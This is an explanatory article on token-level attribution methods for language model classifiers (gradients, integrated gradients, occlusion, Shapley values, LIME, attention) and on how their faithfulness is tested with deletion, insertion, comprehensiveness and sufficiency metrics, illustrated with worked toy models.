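# Faithfulness and confidence in the evaluation of token-level explanations of language models

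## What is a token-level explanation, and how are its scores computed?

A token-level explanation is a list of numbers, one for each token in a text, that measure how much each token contributed to a language model's output. Tokens are the words or word pieces that the model reads as single units. A common word such as "great" is usually one token, while a rare word may take up several. An attribution method computes the numbers, which are called attribution scores, though many papers call them saliency or importance scores.

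Token-level explanations are usually computed for a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into classes. A sentiment classifier, for example, gives a film review one probability of being "positive" and another of being "negative", and the two add up to one. Suppose it gives "This movie is great" a probability of 0.95 of being positive. An attribution method takes the model, the sentence and the class "positive", and returns one score per token, presumably with the largest on "great". Software usually shows the scores as a heatmap, with darker shading on words that score higher. Readers do not always interpret the shading correctly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked 50 crowdworkers to rate the importance of words in 150 shaded sentences, and found that word length influenced the ratings and that bar charts removed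 this effect.

Developers use attribution scores to check whether a classifier relies on the words it should. To be useful for this, the scores must be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model used. It also helps if they carry some information about the model's confidence, since models can predict the same class with 99% or 55% confidence.

In the formulas below, x is the input, xᵢ is its i-th token and f(x) is the output for the class in question. Some studies take f(x) to be the probability. Others take the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, as do Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts the main methods into one notation. A toy model makes the formulas easier to follow. It reads four words, and xᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent:

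f(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

The output is 1.0 when all four words are present. Each word adds a fixed amount regardless of which others are present, so the contributions are those amounts, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4.

### Scores from gradients

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each part of the input:

scoreᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient with respect to xᵢ measures how fast the output would change if xᵢ changed by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), a paper on image classifiers, used gradients to map the regions of a picture that mattered for a given class, and called the result a saliency map. In the four-word model, the gradient is the list of coefficients.

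A real language model needs one more step, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the gradient has one entry for each of them. To get a single score per token, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, used the two most common options. For a gradient vector g with d entries these are

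mean = (g₁ + … + g_d) / d

L2 norm = √(g₁² + … + g_d²)

The choice matters more than it seems to. Take embeddings of only two numbers and three tokens with the gradients below.

| Token | Gradient | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, −0.4) | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| B | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| C | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.07 |

A and B have opposite gradients but the same norm, because squaring an entry discards its sign. The norm therefore shows that a token matters, but not whether it counts for or against the class. The mean keeps a sign, but positive and negative entries cancel, so B and C have the same mean even though the output is far more sensitive to B. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging over so many values smooths out the differences between tokens, while the norm amplifies them.

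Gradients have another limitation that no choice of aggregation fixes. They measure how the output responds to a change in the input, but a user who asks why the model gave this output wants to know what each word contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model of future capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which is the right answer for someone deciding where to invest the next dollar. But if x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, x₁ accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and x₂ for only $10,000, so ranking the investments by contribution reverses the gradient's order.

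Input times gradient corrects for this by multiplying the slope by the value of the input:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The method multiplies a token's embedding entry by entry with the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding, then takes the mean or a norm of the products. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes that the sum of the products is a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input went to zero. The mean is that sum divided by the embedding's dimension, d, so unlike a norm, it preserves the sign and order of the estimates.

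The first-order estimate can be inaccurate because it extends the slope at x in a straight line to zero, and a neural network's output rarely follows a straight line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and input times gradient both give x a score of 0, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this saturation, and it happens with probabilities too. In a two-class model, the slope of the probability p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so gradients of the probability tend to shrink as the model becomes more certain.

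Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, averages the slope over a whole path. The user picks a baseline x′, an input meant to stand for the absence of information. For text this can be a sequence of all-zero embeddings. The method then moves in a straight line from x′ to x and collects the gradient along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

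Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) presents DeepLIFT, which also handles saturation by comparing the input with a reference input, but uses a modified backward pass through the network.

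### Scores from removing words

The other large group of methods needs no gradients. It changes the text, runs the model again and compares outputs. Occlusion is the simplest of these:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

The idea also came from image classification, where *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering parts of an image and observing the classifier's output. For text, a zero vector or a mask token, for example, replaces the removed word. Scoring a text of n tokens takes n + 1 runs of the model. In the four-word model, removing the fourth word lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.6, so its score is 0.4.

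Occlusion tests each word only against the full remainder of the text. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, point out that it therefore cannot handle interactions between words. Shapley values try to. They come from a 1953 result in game theory by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a payout among players who earned it together; here the tokens are the players and the output is the payout. Let N be the set of all n tokens, S a subset of them, and v(S) the output when only the tokens in S are present. The Shapley value of token i is

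φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every subset S that leaves out i. The last bracket is what token i adds to S. The factor in front is the probability that, if the tokens arrived in random order, exactly those in S would arrive before i. So the formula gives the average amount that a token adds on arrival, over all possible orders.

The number of subsets doubles with every extra token. The tweets in one dataset that Atanasova and colleagues used have about 20 tokens each, which means about a million subsets, and the film reviews in another average 835 tokens. Shapley value sampling avoids the full sum by averaging over a limited number of random orders. The estimate is correct on average, and according to Sarpong and Commey, its variance falls in proportion to the number of orders drawn. It still takes a lot of computation, because each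 order requires about n runs of the model. It also still depends on what the model sees in place of an absent token, which the formula doesn't specify.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, also removes many words at once, but it fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. The method represents the text as a string of ones and zeros for words present and absent. It draws random variants z with some of the words gone and records the classifier's output f(z) for each. It then looks for the linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ that minimises

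Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the cosine distance between the variant and the original text, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as that distance grows, so variants closer to the original count for more. The fitted weights w₁ to wₙ are the scores. To keep the explanation short, the method also limits how many words can have a nonzero weight.

The same paper shows that such scores can expose a problem that accuracy alone would not. It explains a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

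### Attention weights

Many language models come with numbers that look like ready-made attribution scores. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer replaces the vector at position j by a weighted average over all positions:

yⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ · h(xᵢ)

where h is a learned transformation and the aᵢⱼ are the attention weights, which are never negative and sum to one. To explain a classifier such as BERT, a 2018 model from Google, people typically read off the weights at the special token from which the model computes its prediction, in one of the last layers, averaged over the parallel attention units. In the example of Lyu and colleagues, the review "This movie is great. I love it." yields the highest weights on "great" and "love", apart from special tokens.

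There are reasons to doubt that attention weights explain a model's predictions. By the last layers, the vector at each position includes information from other words, so a weight on the position of "great" is not a weight on the word "great". The weights also have no sign, and they are the same whichever class one wants to explain. Lyu and colleagues recount the dispute over using these weights as explanations. In 2019 Jain and Wallace constructed attention weights that were very different from a model's own but left its predictions almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that these weights were artificial and that training seldom produces them. Pruthi and colleagues then trained models to put minimal attention on "he" and "she" while still using those words to predict a person's occupation. That result makes it hard to accept attention weights as an explanation without a separate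 test.

### Where the methods agree and where they part

On the four-word model, occlusion, input times gradient, Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give the scores (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4). Occlusion removes one word and measures the change in output, which equals that word's coefficient. Input times gradient multiplies the coefficient by the input, which is 1. Shapley values average what each word adds over the 24 possible orders, and here each word adds the same amount in every order. Ancona and colleagues proved that input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion are equivalent on a linear model. They also found that a very shallow network trained on film reviews behaved almost as if each word counted independently of its context, and the methods gave equivalent results on it.

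Most language models are not like that. For example, the "x₁ or x₂" model outputs 1 if at least one of two words is present. "Superb" and "brilliant" might work this way in a review if either word is enough to determine the output. When both are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion scores both words 0, even though the output depends only on them. Shapley values average over both orders in which the words can be added. The first word added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word gets an average of 0.5.

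Occlusion fails in the opposite way on the "x₁ and x₂" model, which outputs 1 only if both words are present. Removing either word takes the output to 0, so occlusion gives each word full credit. The table below compares the methods on both models. The gradient methods need smooth versions of the models, so they use x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for "or" and x₁x₂ for "and". LIME uses all four variants of the text, with no cap on the number of words, and weights of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each one-word text and 0.1 for the empty text.

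| Method | "x₁ or x₂" | "x₁ and x₂" |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Input times gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.8) |

The LIME row depends on how the four variants are weighted. If they count equally, it becomes (0.5, 0.5) for both models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME's usual weights do not in general reproduce Shapley values, and derived weights that do.

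Unlike the other methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness, which means their scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline.

score₁ + … + scoreₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property called completeness. Each small step along the path from the baseline changes the output by the sum of slope times step over all the inputs, and these changes add up to the total difference. Exact Shapley values are also complete because, in any single order, adding the tokens one at a time goes from the empty text to the full one, so the changes in output add up to the total. A sampled estimate may miss the total slightly if it draws separate orders for each token. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes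 that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score, so that a score of 0.3 stands for 0.3 units of the output. Taking the L2 norm loses this meaning, since it yields no negative scores even when the output lies below the baseline.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but puts little constraint on how that sum is divided. A method that gave each word of the four-word model 0.25 would satisfy it. Even the two complete methods in the table can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, the smaller value, while Shapley values split it evenly. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. The scores can also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that moving it from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in the "and" model changes the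 integrated gradients from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), because only the second word then differs from the baseline.

Such conflicts are common outside toy examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Some of that disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, as occlusion and Shapley values do. But a developer who wants to know which words a classifier used can't choose a method from the formulas alone, so the scores have to be tested against the model itself.

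Atanasova and colleagues proposed five properties to measure, and applied them to text classifiers of three architectures on three datasets:

- Agreement with human annotation is the overlap between the scores and the words that people marked as the reasons for the correct label.
- Confidence indication is how closely one can predict the model's probability for its chosen class from the attribution scores alone.
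- Faithfulness, in their version, is how much the model's performance drops as mask tokens replace the highest-scored words.
- Rationale consistency is whether two models with the same architecture get similar scores on an input when their internal activations on it are similar.
- Dataset consistency is whether two inputs get similar scores from one model when they produce similar activations inside it.

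## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful to a model?

Two of the properties Atanasova and colleagues measured, agreement with human annotation and faithfulness, are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confused them, and define each separately. A faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", while a plausible explanation is convincing to people. Agreement with human annotation measures plausibility, because annotators mark the words that would persuade them and know nothing about the model.

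An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. Lyu and colleagues give two extreme examples. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could understand it. A list of the words people say they would use to classify a review, presented as the model's explanation, would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

An explanation's usefulness to people is also weak evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the heatmaps of content words more and so make better decisions, yet every heatmap would be wrong about which tokens the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to leave out human judgements of the explanation. They also want the tests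 to leave out the correct labels, since a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes too.

An implausible heatmap is hard to interpret for the same reason. Lyu and colleagues note that if a sentiment classifier's highest scores fall on "the" and "a", either the scores are wrong or the classifier relies on those words. The header words that LIME highlighted for the atheism classifier looked just as odd, but the training data suggested that the classifier did rely on them.

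### Three assumptions behind the tests

Nobody can observe a model's "reasoning process" and compare it with a list of scores, so in practice researchers have defined faithfulness by whatever test they used. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests rest on three assumptions, which they call the model, prediction and linearity assumptions.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. Researchers can test a method by training a second model to imitate the first and comparing the method's explanations of the two. The assumption also supports testing explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as decision trees, by counting how often their predictions match the model's. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption and give a strong counterexample.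 Given the same input, different sorting algorithms return the same list but use different steps, so a faithful explanation of each should be different.

According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The matching test changes the input slightly, in a way that barely affects the output, and checks that the scores barely change either. This assumption can fail too. Lyu and colleagues describe two pictures of a cat that differ only in the length of its fur. A classifier might recognise the cat by its body shape in one and by its ears in the other, so faithful scores would differ. The test is also hard to apply to text, which has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. The model may process even a close synonym quite differently, and adding noise to an embedding can produce a vector that corresponds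 to no word.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. A heatmap can be faithful only under this assumption. Erasure tests also rely on it. They check whether removing the highest-scored tokens changes the output, or whether removing the lowest-scored tokens leaves it the same. Two popular metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are erasure tests. But words in a sentence are rarely independent. For example, "good" counts in favour of a film in "a good film" and against it in "not a good film". A separate problem is that removing words can leave text unlike anything the model saw in training.

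### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

These assumptions are more useful for refuting faithfulness than for establishing it. A single pair of models or inputs can show that a method violates one of them, but proving that a method satisfies them would mean covering a huge number of cases. Most of the papers Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed found a counterexample and declared a method unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to ask only whether an explanation method is faithful or not, because the answer is known in advance. An explanation is a much smaller approximation of what the model does, so it has to lose information, and there will always be inputs on which it doesn't match the model's behavior. If every method fails, the result cannot help a developer choose between them. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. For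 example, it might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering. They did not propose a scale, and left that as a challenge to the field.

A scale of this kind needs to account for how much each word matters. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about explanations that models write in ordinary prose. An existing test inserted a word into the input and, if the predicted label changed, checked whether the explanation mentioned the word. That test treats a word as relevant if it moves a label's probability from 49% to 51%, but not if it moves it from 1% to 49%. The paper also notes that an explanation could pass by repeating the whole input. A heatmap that shades every word could pass in the same way, so a good metric has to reward low scores on unimportant words as well as high scores on important ones.

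### The dispute over attention weights

The debate about attention shows how much these choices matter. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use attention to combine the results. They reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

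Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and occlusion. On film reviews, their rank correlation averaged 0.37 with gradients and was about 0.3 with occlusion. Gradients and occlusion generally agreed much better. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention agreed weakly because the recurrent network, like a transformer, mixes information across positions. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65.

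In their other experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and searched, for each text, for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found such weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive either way. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible. Simply shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of 0.006. But when the model found that a patient had diabetes, typically from a few telling words in the medical notes, changing the weights did change the prediction.

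Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A trained part of the network computes these weights, and Jain and Wallace had replaced them directly, separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce the new ones. Film reviews averaged 179 tokens and the weights had to match only one output number, so it was unsurprising that other weights could do so. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers an explanation, even if it isn't the only possible one.

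So they trained a complete second model, an "adversary", to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This was harder than changing the weights for one text at a time, but it worked. On film reviews, the adversary scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.902 for the original. The average distance between their attention weights was 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

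Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked whether the two sets of weights were equally informative. They gave each set to a simple network that processes each word without its context, and compared the results with those from equal weights and from weights the network learned itself. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
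|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three of the four datasets, and the adversary's were usually poor guides. This is good evidence that the original weights pick out informative words, but weaker evidence that the original model relied on those words, since the adversary predicted just as well with weights that were little use to another model.

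Whether attention is an explanation therefore depends on what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the existence of alternatives is no objection if an explanation only has to be plausible. If it has to be faithful, they say, the adversary should worry anyone looking for the one true explanation. But that conclusion requires the model assumption. Without it, the original model and the adversary might rely on different words, and each set of weights might be faithful to its own model.

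*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone should prefer attention to gradients, occlusion and similar methods. Both sides of the debate were looking for the input tokens that mattered most to a prediction, and those methods are designed to find them. This argument seems right for a developer who wants attribution scores, although the methods have problems of their own.

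### What a list of scores cannot express

Even with full access to the model, there may be no list of scores that describes it correctly. In the "or" model, removing either word alone changes nothing, so each score must be 0. But removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores must also add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 0.

One can still ask which scores come closest. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, define the deletion error for a set of removed words S as

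error(S) = | f(x) − f(x without S) − Σ scoreᵢ |

where the sum runs over the words in S. It is the gap between the actual drop in output and the drop that the scores predict. For the "or" model, the errors are as follows.

| Scores | First word removed | Second word removed | Both removed | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2), Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
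| (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The total error cannot go below 1. Any positive score causes an error when its word is removed alone, and any amount by which the two scores sum to less than 1 is an error when both words are removed. Occlusion and Shapley values therefore tie on total error. Shapley values have a lower maximum error than occlusion, but scores of 1/3, which neither method produces, have a lower one still.

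The "and" model has the same difficulty in reverse. Removing either word or both lowers the output by 1, so each word's score must be 1, but the two scores must also sum to 1. You et al. prove a lower bound on the total error for "and" models of any length and calculate that it grows exponentially with the number of words. At least some of this growth comes from the number of possible removals, which doubles with each added word.

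You et al. solve this by scoring groups of words as well as single words. Removing any word in a group also removes the group's score. The "or" model is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so each word gets a score of 1 and the pair gets −1. Removing the first word takes away 1 and −1, a predicted change of 0. Removing both words takes away all three scores, a predicted change of 1. Both predictions are correct. You et al. also prove that this works for any polynomial, with at most one group per term. However, even a short text has far more possible groups than a heatmap can show.

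### What the impossibility theorems prove

The "or" model is one awkward case, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change from the baseline output. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model's output is a sum of functions of one feature each. Integrated gradients have both properties, as does SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method based on Shapley values.

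Suppose a user has a feature's score and wants to know how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising the feature a little would raise or lower the output. The user picks some rule for deciding between the two answers from the score. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's guaranteed rates of success when one answer or the other is true. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

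which is no better than tossing a coin, since a coin gets 0.5 on each.

The reason is that a score and the model's behaviour near the input can vary independently. Integrated gradients gave a score of 1 at x = 2 to the saturated function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The function f(x) = x/2 gets the same score because it also rises from 0 to 1 by that point. A small change to x there affects f but not the saturated function, and the user cannot tell from the score alone which function produced it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model behaves that way and receives that score.

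The result depends on several conditions:

- The features must be continuous, or at least take more than a few values.
- The baseline must lie outside the region that the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models must be rich enough to include suitable functions made of straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and there the scores are reliable.
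- The guarantee must hold for every model in the set, including the least favourable.

The last condition leaves open whether the methods do better on models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

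These results do not rule out attribution scores for text. The experiments did not include text, and the theorem does not directly cover removing words, because a word can only be present or absent. It concerns small changes, such as nudging an embedding. Different methods suit different questions. The plain gradient, for example, is reliable for sufficiently small changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues also prove, even though it missed the saturated function's rise from 0 to 1.

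They therefore advise deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly. This always works in principle but can require many runs of the model. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features takes about 20,000 runs, assuming a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

### Faithfulness as agreement with interventions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution method as faithful only relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance. An intervention is a change to the input or to the model's internal variables, such as replacing a token with a mask. A faithful method has to meet two conditions.

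The first is agreement. For every intervention in the set, the scores must predict the effect on the output to within the tolerance ξ:

| Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ | ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the observed change in the logit and Δ̂ℓ is the change the scores predict. The other condition is validity, which requires that the model's training has prepared it for the changed inputs. Otherwise, the observed change may only show how the model reacts to unfamiliar inputs.

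Under this definition, whether occlusion or Shapley values are faithful to the "or" model depends on which removals are in the set, so there is no need to decide which method is faithful in general. Here the model's output is the logit, and the prediction is the sum of the removed words' scores. If the set contains only the removals of single words, occlusion is faithful with a tolerance of 0, and Shapley values are off by 0.5. If it contains only the removal of both words together, Shapley values are exactly right, and occlusion is off by 1. If it contains all three removals, a pair of scores can be faithful only if the tolerance is at least 1/3.

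The definition also replaces the hidden "reasoning process" with measurable effects. The drawback is that any scores that are faithful to one sorting algorithm are also faithful to another, however differently they work, because both respond identically to every change in the input. We could distinguish the algorithms only by intervening on their internal steps.

The user chooses the interventions, and some choices make the test too easy. Occlusion scores always pass when each intervention occludes a single word, because each score is the observed change. Madsen and colleagues are stricter about models they call inherently interpretable, requiring the predicted change to be computed without running the model on the changed input.

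The user also has to choose the tolerance, and the same tolerance on logits allows a larger change in probability when the model is uncertain than when it is confident. In a two-class model, raising one logit by 1 takes a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.996.

Whether masking a word is a valid intervention depends on how developers trained the model. Madsen and colleagues trained their own model, Steerling-8B, to restore masked tokens, so its training text already used masks to mark missing words. Most language models learn to predict the next token, and their training text usually contains no masks, so masking a word is not a valid intervention unless developers add masked text in further training. Even then, someone has to decide how closely a test input must resemble the training text to count as familiar.

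## How do deletion and insertion tests turn a ranking of words into a score?

Most faithfulness tests for text remove words. In a deletion test, a researcher removes the highest-scored token, then the two highest together, and so on until nothing is left, and records the model's output each time. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall steeply at the start. An insertion test begins with an emptied text and adds the tokens back, highest score first, so the output should rise steeply at the start. Each test produces a curve, which researchers reduce to a single number. They use several formulas for this, which can give quite different numbers for the same explanation.

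### Deletion and insertion on images

Both tests come from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed the deletion test for photographs. They ranked small regions of a photograph by their heatmap scores and replaced them with random pixel values, starting with the highest. Each region was 9 pixels by 9, and after 100 replacements about 16% of the image was gone. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

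AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x) − f(x after k removals) ]

L is the number of removals, and the result is an average over all the images. A steep early fall makes the AOPC large. Since damaging any part of a photograph may lower the output, Samek and colleagues also removed regions in random order for comparison. On one collection of photographs, removing regions in the order given by gradients lowered the output less than removing them at random.

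*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) added the insertion test and measured the area under each curve. A good explanation has a small area for deletion and a large area for insertion. The two tests hide pixels in different ways, so insertion is not the exact reverse of deletion. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image, because the classifier might label an oval patch on a blank background as a balloon. The deletion test sets pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

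*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is preferable to insertion because it begins with images close to the original, while insertion begins with an arbitrary one. It also reports that sharply focused heatmaps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out heatmaps tend to do better on insertion.

### The same tests on four words

The four-word model f(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ illustrates the calculation. Each word's correct score is its coefficient, so the correct ranking is x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃. The table shows the model's output as words are deleted in that order, deleted in the reverse order, and added back to an empty text.

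| Words removed or added | Output, highest removed first | Fall from 1.0 | Output, lowest removed first | Fall from 1.0 | Output, highest added first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, average the fall over the N removals and leave out the row where nothing is missing:

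AOPC = 1/N · Σₖ₌₁ᴺ [ f(x) − f(x after k removals) ]

Removing the highest-scored words first gives an average fall of (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0)/4 = 0.75. The reverse order gives (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.0)/4 = 0.50. The formula of Samek and colleagues includes the zero in the first row and divides by five, so it gives 0.60 and 0.40 for the same falls. If we join the points with straight lines, the areas that Petsiuk and colleagues use are 0.375 under the deletion curve and 0.625 under the insertion curve. These areas add up to 1 only because each word in this model contributes a fixed amount.

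An AOPC of 0.75 is hard to judge without a reference point. On this model, random orders average 0.625, and the lowest and highest possible scores are 0.50 and 0.75. A score of 0.6 is therefore slightly worse than chance.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The best-known versions for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Some of the models they tested pick out a passage as their explanation, known as a rationale. For a rationale R, the benchmark has two measures of faithfulness:

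comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Here f is the probability of the predicted class. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words the model used should lower f, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should keep f near its original value. If the rationale in the four-word model is the second and fourth words, comprehensiveness is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and sufficiency is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. Either measure can be negative. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, the top tokens chosen by LIME had an average sufficiency of −0.079, so the model was on average more confident given only those tokens than given the full input.

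To apply these measures to attribution scores, we need to choose how many tokens belong to the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues handle this in two ways. The first is to take as many tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. This uses human annotations in a faithfulness test, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to avoid, but only to set the rationale's length. The second is to average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They call this average AOPC as well.

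Suppose a model gives its predicted label for a review a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 when the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens are deleted. The falls from 0.95 add up to 1.95. DeYoung and colleagues also count the intact text, where the fall is 0, and divide by six, so comprehensiveness is 0.325. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses the same percentages but divides by five, which gives 0.39. The choice of divisor cannot change which method scores highest within a study, but it makes comparing comprehensiveness between papers risky.

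The percentages also suit long texts better than short ones. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI, another of the seven datasets, average 16 tokens. For an average pair, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so the result depends partly on how the software rounds.

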